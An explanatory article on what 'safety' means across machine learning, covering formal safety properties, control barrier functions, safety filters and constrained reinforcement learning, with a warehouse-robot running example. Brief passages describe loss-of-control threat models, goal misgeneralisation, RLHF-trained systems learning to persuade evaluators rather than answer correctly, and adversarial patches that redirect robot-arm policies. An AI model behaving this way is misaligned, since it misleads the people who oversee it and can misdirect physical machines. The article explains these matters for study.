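# What "safe" means in machine learning: safe reinforcement learning, robustness and distributional shift under the AI safety label

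## Background: learning systems and the different questions asked about their safety

Several branches of machine learning describe their aim as safety but mean different things by it. Some researchers call a robot's controller safe when it guarantees that the robot never enters a forbidden state. Others apply the word to a learner that keeps penalties for unwanted behavior under a limit, to an image classifier that still answers correctly after someone has tampered with the picture, or to a model that flags inputs unlike those in its training data. All of this work is called AI safety, as is catastrophic-risk research, which tries to prevent very large harms from advanced AI, including human extinction.

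### How a system learns

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the programmer writes a training procedure, and that procedure determines the system's behaviour. The dominant form is deep learning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as adjusting the strengths of connections, or weights, in a network of simple processing units. When the network gets a training example wrong, an algorithm changes the weights so that the network does better.

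In supervised learning, the training examples come with answers. A developer collects photographs of warehouse floors, people label each one ("pallet", "forklift"), and the training procedure fits a function from photograph to label. The function is meant to label new photographs. A distribution assigns a probability to every input that could turn up, and the labeled photographs are a sample from one distribution. If the new photographs come from the same distribution, good performance on labeled examples held back from training is good evidence that the function will work well in use. That evidence is much weaker if the new photographs come from a different distribution, for example because they show another building or the same building at night.

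Reinforcement learning has no answer sheet. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, draws the contrast this way: the learner never receives the correct action as a label, only a reward after it has acted. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the current temperature of the room. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the temperature lies within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "heater on below 70°F", though in general a policy may give each action a probability. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Training tries to raise the return, which adds up the rewards and counts later ones for less:

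G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 only the next reward counts, while near 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A high γ matters whenever a good policy has to give up some reward early on. In Bista's example, a drone with a low battery is serving a crowd of users. Staying put brings the most reward now, but flying off to recharge may bring more in the end.

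This set-up creates two safety problems. A learner that starts with no knowledge of the task discovers that an action is bad by taking it. Training also optimizes the reward as written, so it does not account for anything the designer left out.

A language model begins with something close to supervised learning. Developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. The trained model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage, gets the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

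Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) helps turn such a model into an assistant. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train the model on well-written questions and answers until it reliably responds in that format. They then ask people which of several responses they prefer, and use those choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score any response. In the last step, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The terms from the thermostat example still apply, though somewhat loosely. The language model is the policy, a whole response counts as one action, and an episode usually consists of one prompt and one response.

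The score is at best a proxy for what people want, as Lambert notes. Optimising it too hard can produce high scores and poor answers, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback made systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

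### What catastrophic-risk research worries about

Research on catastrophic risk starts from the size of the harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind address incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

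Shah and colleagues sort the routes to such harm partly by who, if anyone, intends it. In misuse, a person instructs the system to do damage. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, in a broad sense of "know". A mistake is harm that the system did not foresee. In their example, an AI agent that runs a power grid has no information that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it. Structural risks come from many people, organisations and systems interacting, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside, largely because they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with them. This choice matters because a robot that drives into someone has usually made a mistake in this sense.

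The worry about misalignment leads to the worry about loss of control, a phrase Bengio and colleagues use for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that work on the subject often doesn't define control. Experts disagree about the danger. Some find human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity.

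Such a tendency could come from a badly chosen goal, as when a reward leaves out something that matters. It could also arise when the goal was fine. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it had learned to go to that place rather than to the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

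An aligned AI system can still be misused. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because an AGI that faithfully pursues the aims of the people in charge of it is also a powerful tool for people with terrible aims. They think some ways of aligning a system could in principle avoid this tradeoff, but that many current techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

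### Five questions about a warehouse robot

In some warehouses, people pick and pack goods while mobile robots on the same floor carry plastic totes between the aisles and the packing stations. *CARVS* (2026) describes such centres and presents a planning algorithm for them. Such robots typically navigate using hand-designed software. In *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) instead ran learned policies on one. Each policy takes images from a single camera, route information and the robot's own state, and outputs velocity commands. Training combined imitation of an expert navigation program with reinforcement learning in simulation, where an episode ended when the robot reached its goal, hit something or ran out of time.

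Their results show how a change of distribution can affect a policy's performance. One version of the policy was trained in a simulated copy of the test building. Another was trained the same way, but with photorealistic versions of the simulated footage added. On a winding course between robots and dollies, the two versions had almost the same success rate in simulation, 72% and 71%. In the real building, the first reached the goal in 54.8% of trials and the second in 83.3%.

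Suppose a robot of this kind carries boxes in a busy warehouse, and its owner asks whether it is safe. The owner might mean any of five questions. Can it ever hit a person? Is the damage it causes below a set limit on average? Does a sticker on a box fool it? Does it detect a kind of object it has never seen? Would a far more capable successor still pursue the owner's aims?

Trials alone cannot show that a robot will never collide with anything. On the real winding course, the less successful of the two policies had no collisions, while the more successful one averaged 0.24 per trial. But each scenario ran for only about thirty trials, and a robot that hits something once in fifty trips has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of completing thirty without a collision. When Abi Hana and colleagues had other robots drive across the robot's path, that first policy averaged 0.10 collisions per trial.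 More trials would give a better estimate of the collision rate, but ruling out collisions takes an argument about every situation the robot could get into.

The owner could also look for safeguards outside the policy. *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026) describes laser-based safety zones that make a warehouse robot halt or retreat whenever a person approaches. If the scanner and brakes are reliable, what the policy has learned hardly matters. Their reliability needs checking, though, because Abi Hana and colleagues' robot still ran into things even with a safety scanner that forced it to stop.

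Average damage is a different measure because good trips can offset bad ones. Rewards allow the same offsetting. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) uses a reward that includes one penalty for starting a collision and a smaller one for every further moment of contact. These penalties discourage collisions without ruling them out. Suppose that a delivery earns 10 points and a collision loses 50. A cautious policy that completes 60 out of 100 trips and never collides earns 600 points. A bolder policy that completes 90 and collides on 5 earns 650, so training will favor it. The owner can rule out the bolder policy by capping collisions at one per hundred trips, but that still permits one collision. A robot that never touches a person may also exceed the cap by repeatedly hitting shelves.

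The sticker question assumes that someone wants the robot to fail. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed printed patches to disrupt policies that control robot arms. In simulation, one patch cut a policy's average success from 95.5% to 32.5%. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports that, in 8 of 15 trials with a real arm, a patch on a wall made the robot pick up a watch when its instruction was to pick up a toy bee. Such failures need not hurt anybody. A warehouse robot might carry a box to the wrong bay while still moving slowly and stopping for people. Resisting every patch also doesn't make a robot physically safe, since it may still have poor brakes.

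Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a system can cope with unfamiliar things in general and still fail when it sees a sticker designed to cause errors. They optimised a patch against one policy, then tested it on a second policy that they had not used in the optimisation. The patch lowered the second policy's average success from 99% to 41.75%, whereas a random patch lowered it only to 92.25%.

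Handling an unfamiliar object safely and detecting that it is unfamiliar are separate abilities. A model that classifies objects using a fixed list of categories has no category for anything outside the list. The released version of the model underlying Abi Hana and colleagues' policies had no category for a dolly or for their own make of robot, and the team had to add both. A laser scanner will stop the robot in front of a dolly whether or not any other component has a category for dollies, so the robot can avoid a collision without detecting that the object is unfamiliar. The robot can also detect an unfamiliar object and still collide, because an alarm that goes off at every such object does not protect a person in the robot's path unless someone has connected it to the brakes.

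That leaves the successor. If the packing station always stood by the north door during training, the policy could have learned to head for the north door, like the agent with the coin. Once the owner moved the station, the robot would deliver to the wrong end of the building. The first four answers would not have revealed this error, because the robot might still hit nobody, stay under its damage limit, ignore every sticker and flag every new object. In a robot that carries totes, the error is a nuisance that somebody can fix by retraining it. Catastrophic-risk researchers fear the same kind of error in a far more capable system with wide access and the ability to resist correction.

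The implication also fails in the other direction. A successor that pursues exactly what its owner wants can still misjudge a braking distance and hit someone, which Shah and colleagues would class as a mistake. A sticker can also make it misread what it sees. If its owner wants to hurt people, pursuing the owner's goals is itself dangerous, so even a yes to the last question settles only part of what catastrophic-risk research covers.

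Each of the five questions nonetheless counts as AI safety in somebody's usage. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find no consensus on which topics belong to the field, and argue that where the boundary is drawn influences what researchers read, whom they work with and whom outsiders treat as experts. A shared name might bring together people working on related problems, but it might also lead people to mistake a yes to one question for a yes to another.

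## Safety as a provable property in formal methods and control theory

To rule out collisions, the warehouse owner needs an argument that covers every situation the robot could get into. Computer scientists worked out how to make such arguments about programs before control engineers applied them to machines. The computer scientists used "safety" to mean one kind of property that these arguments can prove.

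### Safety and liveness in programs

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) dealt with programs in which several processes run at once and can interleave their steps in too many orders to test. He divided what a programmer has to prove into two kinds of property. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. For a program with a single process and correct input, the safety property is that it never stops with a wrong output, and the liveness property is that it eventually stops.

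In a note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport writes that he "stole" the terms "safety" and "liveness" from Petri nets, which are diagrams that model concurrent processes by moving tokens from place to place. The terms have similar but formally very different meanings there. Safety of a Petri net is one particular safety property, but liveness of a Petri net is not a liveness property.

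"Something will not happen" is still informal. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls that he made safety rigorous in 1984 and that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for liveness a year later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (a program that halts repeats its last state forever) and a property as a set of executions. A property P is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

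if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the execution σ, and β is any infinite sequence of states that might follow. σᵢ is a bad prefix if no β makes the whole execution satisfy P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued so that the whole execution satisfies P.

If the warehouse robot must never touch a person, a film of it up to the first contact is a bad prefix. No finite film can show that the robot has violated the property of eventually reaching the packing station, because it might still arrive later. "Reaches the station within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a robot that hasn't arrived by then has permanently violated it. This requires the state to include a clock.

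Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, let P̄ be the set of executions whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. P̄ is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every execution except those that are in P̄ but not in P. Then P is the intersection of P̄ and L. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some beginning had none, all its continuations would be in P̄ but outside P. But any beginning of an execution in P̄ has a continuation in P, and therefore in L, which is a contradiction.

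The requirement that a robot deliver a tote without touching anyone on the way has a safety part, which forbids contact before delivery, and a liveness part, which requires the delivery. Much of safe reinforcement learning instead limits an average, such as average damage. Such a limit is neither a safety nor a liveness property, because properties in this theory are true or false of a single execution and an average is taken over many.

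### Proof by invariant

In Lamport's first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds at most b messages, and a consumer takes them out. The producer must never add to a full buffer, and the consumer must never take from an empty one. In a slightly simplified version, s counts the messages sent and r the messages received. The producer waits until s − r < b, puts a message in, then adds 1 to s. The consumer waits until s − r > 0, takes a message out, then adds 1 to r.

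If n is the number of messages in the buffer, the claim to prove is that 0 ≤ n ≤ b in every state of every execution. A statement that always holds is called an invariant. The natural way to prove one is by induction, showing that the statement is true at the start and that any step taken while it is true leaves it true.

Here the first attempt at induction fails. Suppose the buffer is full and the producer has passed its check and is about to put a message in. The statement 0 ≤ n ≤ b is true, but the next step makes it false. The program never reaches that state, but the statement does not exclude it. Lamport therefore proved a stronger statement that also tracks how far each process has got. It says that s − r < b while the producer is between its check and its update of s, and that s − r > 0 while the consumer is between its check and its update of r. Neither process can make the other's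 condition false, because the consumer only lowers s − r and the producer only raises it. After the producer puts a message in and before it updates s, the buffer can hold one more message than s − r, but s − r is then below b, so the message fits.

The stronger statement is an inductive invariant, which means that every step from a state that satisfies it leads to another state that satisfies it, even if the program can never reach the first state. Finding an inductive invariant is usually the hard part. The proof then only has to check each kind of step, however many executions there are.

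Proving liveness requires a different argument. The usual one, which Merz describes in *Formal specification and verification*, assigns a measure to each state and shows that the measure keeps falling until the program reaches its goal. For the robot, the measure might be the number of aisles still to cross. The proof must also assume that no process waits forever for its turn.

A producer and consumer that never take a step satisfy the buffer's safety property, since the buffer starts empty and stays empty. Doing nothing likewise satisfies any safety property that holds at the start and that only an action could break. Inaction can violate other safety properties, since a robot that stands still will miss a ten-minute deadline and a drone that stops its rotors in mid-air will fall. But a robot that never moves will never hit a fixed object, so a proof that a robot avoids such collisions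 gives no evidence that it is useful.

### Safe sets and the braking car

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the notion of safety back to Lamport and adapt it to physical systems. They identify safety with the invariance of a set of states, meaning that a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. Their example of liveness is asymptotic stability, in which the system settles towards a target state. In their view, control theory had given safety much less attention than stability.

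This section takes its terms for sets of states from *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023). The designer first specifies a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. A safe set lies wholly outside the failure set, and some controller can keep the system in it forever. The largest such set, the maximal safe set, contains every state from which failure is avoidable. It is usually smaller than the set of non-failure states, because some of those states lead to failure whatever the controller does.

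A car is driving straight at a wall at speed v = 20 m/s, and its maximum braking is a = 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 m. At 35 m from the wall, the car would pass a check for collisions because it has hit nothing, but it is already outside the maximal safe set. Even with full braking, it will hit the wall about 2.6 seconds later at about 7 m/s. In the language of bad prefixes, no physically possible continuation of the drive so far avoids the wall.

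Even researchers who work on this problem use the terms differently. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) also studies a braking car, but it defines the "safe set" as the states that violate no constraint now, and the "feasible set" as the states from which a given policy will never violate one. By this definition, the car at 35 m is in the safe set.

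### Computing the safe set

Reachability analysis finds the maximal safe set by working out, for each state, how well the best possible controller could do. Let l(x) be the margin by which state x avoids failure, such as the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at x and the controller does everything it can to keep that margin large. If time advances in steps, V satisfies

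V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

where u is the control input and f(x, u) is the next state. The maximal safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0. For the braking car, the best controller brakes fully, so V = d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the wall. At 50 m and 20 m/s the value is 10, the room left over after an emergency stop. At 35 m it is −5.

Few systems have such a simple formula, so engineers usually solve the equation numerically on a grid of states. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, do this for a small car on a race track, using two numbers for its position and one each for its heading, speed and rate of turn. Their grid has about 159 million points. A sixth number with fifty possible values would raise that to about eight billion. The grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which in practice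 limits the method to systems with about six, unless the problem's structure lets engineers break it up.

A control barrier function avoids computing the whole of V. It is a function h that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it, and that meets a condition on how fast it may fall. At every state in the set, some available control input must achieve

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary of the set h is 0, so the condition requires that h not decrease. That is the test for invariance that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found in the 1940s. Further inside, h may decrease, but the limit on its speed tightens as the boundary approaches. Any sufficiently smooth controller that respects the condition keeps the system in the set forever, given one further technical requirement on h at the boundary. As with an inductive invariant, nobody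 has to simulate every journey, because the condition concerns one state at a time.

For the braking car, h = d − v²/10 works. If the car brakes at rate u, then dh/dt = −v(1 − u/5). Full braking makes dh/dt zero, so the car can always meet the condition from inside the set. With α(h) = h, a car at 20 m/s has to brake as follows.

| Distance to wall | h | Least braking that meets the condition |
|---|---|---|
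| 60 m | 20 | none |
| 50 m | 10 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 35 m | −5 | 6.25 m/s², more than the brakes can give |

α determines how early the braking starts. With α(h) = 10h, a car at this speed can wait until 42 m to brake, while with α(h) = h/2 it must start at 80 m. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats α as a tuning parameter, with settings that range from a bare check that the system stays in the set to a cautious supervisor.

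Finding a valid h is harder than using one. Distance alone does not work for the car, because braking changes the speed at once but the distance only later. A standard remedy, the high-order barrier function, limits the speed in proportion to the distance, but it does not account for how strong the brakes are. When Wang and colleagues tried it on the race car, the resulting "safe set" included many states from which the car could not stay on the track. With the same setting, the method would classify the car as safe at 35 m from the wall at any speed up to 70 m/s. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that there may be no input that satisfies both the safety condition and the limits of the motors.

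### Safety filters

A safety filter can use a barrier function or a reachability value to check each action an unverified controller proposes before the machine carries it out. Hsu and colleagues describe three parts of such a filter. The fallback is a policy that can keep the system safe when starting from certain states. The monitor passes an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. The intervention scheme replaces or adjusts any action that fails this check.

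Suppose the car's filter runs ten times a second, with full braking as its fallback. At 43 m and 20 m/s, the controller proposes to hold its speed. A tenth of a second later the car would be at 41 m and could still stop in 40 m, so the filter allows the action. At 41 m, holding speed would take the car to 39 m, too close to stop in time, so the filter brakes instead. The previous check established that braking would work from 41 m, so the fallback is still available.

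Hsu and colleagues prove in general that if the system starts in a state where the fallback passes the monitor's check, the filtered system never enters the failure set, whatever the task controller proposes. Like Lamport's, their proof shows that the condition is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves it. This matters for machine learning because the guarantee holds even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands, or one that is still learning.

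Filters differ in how they override the controller. A switching filter does not intervene until the last moment, then gives the fallback full control. This restricts the controller as little as possible, but if the controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, the machine will jerk as control switches between it and the fallback. A filter based on a barrier function instead selects the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h). For many systems this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve fast enough to run at every control cycle. At 50 m, such a filter would replace a proposal to hold speed with gentle braking at 2.5 m/s².

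A system can be provably safe and still fail to do its job, which is a failure of liveness. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot can stay in a safe set by never moving, and they recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic and took the motorway exit instead. Adding a safety filter can also stop a controller from reaching its target, even if the controller would otherwise reach it from any starting point. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filtered systems can come to rest in the wrong place, repeat the same loop or move away without limit.

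### What a proof takes for granted

Some critics object that such guarantees promise an impossible "absolute safety". Hsu and colleagues reply that a guarantee only establishes conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open whether those conditions hold in practice.

One of them is a model of the dynamics. The 40 m stopping distance depends on the brakes delivering 5 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver between 3 and 5 m/s², and the engineer can allow for this by treating the uncertainty as a disturbance with known bounds and requiring safety in the worst case. The stopping distance then becomes 67 m, so a car at 50 m is safe under the old model but not under the new one. If ice cuts the braking to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 m. The proof is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't apply to the icy road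 because it holds only for braking of at least 3 m/s².

Wider bounds cover more situations but require more caution, especially near people, whose worst-case behaviour is very bad. Engineers can instead require safety with a stated probability. Hsu and colleagues think this approach suits a robot vacuum cleaner, where rare failures may be acceptable, better than a car, because a statistical assessment can obscure a rare but serious kind of event.

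Most of the theory also assumes that the controller knows the true state. A car whose sensor reads 42 m when the wall is 39 m away will pass a check that it should fail.

The remaining assumption is that the written specification includes everything the designer wants to prevent. The braking proof covers only the wall, so it would allow the car to stop on a level crossing. Likewise, a failure set containing only collisions omits the case where a robot carries its tote to the wrong door. In robotics, the designer can often list the worst outcomes in terms of positions and speeds, but this is much harder for the generative AI systems to which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes to extend safety filters.

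### Learned and high-dimensional systems

A walking robot has far more than six state variables, and often its engineers have a simulator but no equations simple enough to analyse. Wang and colleagues recommend learned methods for such cases. If engineers have equations for the dynamics, they can train a neural network to satisfy the reachability equation at sampled states. If they have only a simulator, they can use reinforcement learning to estimate the same value function from trial runs. Neural networks can also represent barrier functions, which takes little computation but requires an existing controller to start from.

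Hao and colleagues compared a learned boundary with the true one in a braking task. They trained a network to estimate the long-run risk of each combination of distance and speed, and computed the true boundary by simulating full braking from a dense grid of states. The two agreed closely over most of the range, with larger errors in regions seldom visited during training. This is encouraging for a two-dimensional problem, but in a problem with fifty dimensions, most of the state space is seldom visited and there is no computed boundary to compare against.

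A learned value function therefore changes what "safe" can mean. The theorems about filters apply to a function that satisfies the condition at every state, but training shows only that a network roughly satisfies it at the sampled states. Hsu and colleagues say that filters relying on a neural network's estimate of safety have been useful in practice but come with no guarantees.

One way to recover a guarantee is to have the network supply a fallback policy and a separate filter check each action before the system takes it. At each control cycle, the filter uses a model with bounded errors to compute all the states the system might pass through if it took the task controller's proposed action and then followed the fallback policy. It permits the action only if every possible path avoids failure and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still.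 If the fallback policy is badly trained, few actions pass the check, but the robot remains safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters built around a fallback policy by identifying the states in which each filter does not override the task controller.

This still requires a model whose errors engineers can bound. Without one, they can estimate from training runs how often the filtered system will fail. Hsu and colleagues note that the resulting guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the training environments and the conditions of use come from the same distribution. An estimate from simulation can therefore be quite inaccurate, as it was for the first of Abi Hana and colleagues' warehouse policies.

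## Safe reinforcement learning and safe exploration

To build a safety filter, an engineer must already know a good deal about which states a machine can recover from. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually know less at the start. They can name the bad outcomes, and perhaps say how many they would tolerate, but the learner has to discover which actions cause them. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning policies with the highest expected return in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints also matters, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition covers two different aims, safety during learning and safety in deployment. A robot that breaks a hundred totes in training and none afterwards achieves only the second.

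### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into two groups. The first changes the optimisation criterion, the quantity that training is meant to increase. The second keeps the criterion and changes exploration, the way the learner picks actions to try. They note that the groups overlap, since a learner with a different objective will also explore differently.

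Reinforcement learning usually maximizes expected return, which ignores how much the return varies between episodes. García and Fernández repeat an example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. The first policy's return can be as low as 44, while the second's is always 310. Ordinary training selects the first policy because its expected return is one point higher.

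The second is better under a worst-case criterion, but such a criterion can make a learner far too cautious. Gaskett tested a worst-case algorithm in a simulated world with cliffs and found it extremely pessimistic. Risk-sensitive criteria compromise by subtracting from the return some multiple of its variance or of the probability of reaching an error state. A constrained criterion still maximizes expected return but allows only policies that keep some other quantity within a bound. Most current work takes this approach.

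The methods that alter exploration aim to prevent accidents during learning. Most learners begin by trying actions more or less at random, and a helicopter that learns to hover this way may crash repeatedly. Designers can give the learner some initial knowledge, let it learn from demonstrations, or have a teacher advise it while it learns. They can also make it less likely to try actions that are dangerous according to a risk measure.

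### Reward with a limit on cost

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each step and a limit d. For a policy π, let

J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] and J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

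where r and c are the reward and cost at each step and E is the average over all the episodes that π might produce. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

The two warehouse policies from the opening section fit this form. The cautious one earns 6 points per trip with no collisions, and the bold one earns 9 points with an average of 0.05 collisions. If each collision has a cost of 1, the owner's cap of one collision per hundred trips becomes a limit of 0.01 per trip, which excludes the bold policy. The robot can still do better than the cautious policy by choosing the bold one at random on a fifth of its trips. It then averages 6.6 points and exactly 0.01 collisions per trip.

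A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for each collision. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) objects that nobody can work out the right penalty from the safety requirement before training. In the warehouse, the two policies tie at a penalty of 60 points. Training favours the bold policy at 50 and the cautious one at 70, but the designer could calculate the 60 only after learning how both policies perform.

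*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem in a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. The robot violated the zone limit heavily when the penalty coefficient was 1, and never learned to earn any reward when it was 5.

Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. They use the function

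L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

where the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. For any given policy, consider the smallest value L can take as λ varies. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, so a larger λ always makes L smaller and there is no lowest value. If the policy respects the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_r(π). The constrained problem is therefore the same as

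max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

because every policy that breaks the limit scores minus infinity and every other policy scores its reward.

In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It changes the policy so as to raise L at the current λ, then updates λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

where α is a step size. While the cost is over the limit, λ rises by an amount proportional to the excess. Each unit of cost then takes more off the score, until training favours a policy with lower cost. Once the cost is under the limit, λ falls again, though never below zero.

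Suppose α is 700 and, for simplicity, that each round of training finds whichever of the two warehouse policies scores better at the current λ.

| Round | λ | Better policy | Collisions per trip | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | bold | 0.05 | +28 |
| 2 | 28 | bold | 0.05 | +28 |
| 3 | 56 | bold | 0.05 | +28 |
| 4 | 84 | cautious | 0 | −7 |
| 5 | 77 | cautious | 0 | −7 |
| 6 | 70 | cautious | 0 | −7 |
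| 7 | 63 | cautious | 0 | −7 |
| 8 | 56 | bold | 0.05 | +28 |

From round 3 on, the pattern repeats every five rounds. Over a full cycle the robot averages 0.01 collisions per trip, exactly the limit, but in every bold round it collides five times as often as the limit allows. Real training changes a neural network gradually and swings less regularly, but it has the same weakness because λ rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Achiam and colleagues note that this kind of method guarantees that the policy respects the limit at convergence, but not that earlier policies do.

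### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay close to the limit. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), takes small steps so that it can use data from the old policy to predict how the new one will behave. It also calculates the multiplier from scratch at each update.

The prediction uses advantages. The reward advantage A_r(s, a) is how much more return the old policy would expect if it took action a in state s just once and then carried on as usual. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the same for cost. Given the current policy π_k, the next one solves

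maximise E[A_r(s, a)]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The states in these averages come from the old policy and the actions from the new one. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's. The trust region is the set of policies whose divergence from the old policy is at most δ.

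The new policy will visit somewhat different states from the old one, so the predicted cost is slightly wrong. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the error:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²

ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. The method therefore guarantees that no update exceeds the limit by more than a certain amount. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which builds on the method, also describes the guarantee as a bound on the size of the worst violation.

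The extra term can be very large. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it comes to 1,400ε. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out no policy unless ε is below about 0.07.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep every policy strictly within the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical. The algorithm used in practice approximates even the looser version, replacing the objective and the cost constraint with linear approximations estimated from a sample of episodes. If the policy has exceeded the limit by so much that no small step can satisfy it, the algorithm takes a step aimed only at reducing cost.

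CPO nevertheless did well in their experiments, which used a simulated point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid. It brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while a Lagrangian learner often overshot or overcorrected. In most of these runs, Achiam and colleagues gave CPO a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Without this margin, CPO still came close to respecting the limit.

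### What the limit applies to

All of these methods limit the average cost. Suppose the limit is 1 per episode. Policy A incurs a cost of 1 in every episode. Policy B incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 1,000 and none in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so the constraint permits both.

Other constraints can distinguish between the two policies. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad episode. An almost-sure constraint requires the cost to stay within its limit with probability 1. Ray and colleagues also mention limits on conditional value at risk, the average cost over some worst fraction of episodes. The two policies compare as follows, where C is the total cost of an episode.

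| Constraint | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost: E[C] ≤ 1 | meets it (1) | meets it (1) |
| Chance: C > 1 in at most 1% of episodes | meets it (0%) | meets it (0.1%) |
| Chance: C > 1 in at most 0.01% of episodes | meets it (0%) | fails (0.1%) |
| Average C over the worst 1% of episodes ≤ 1 | meets it (1) | fails (100) |
| Almost sure: C ≤ 1 with probability 1 | meets it | fails |

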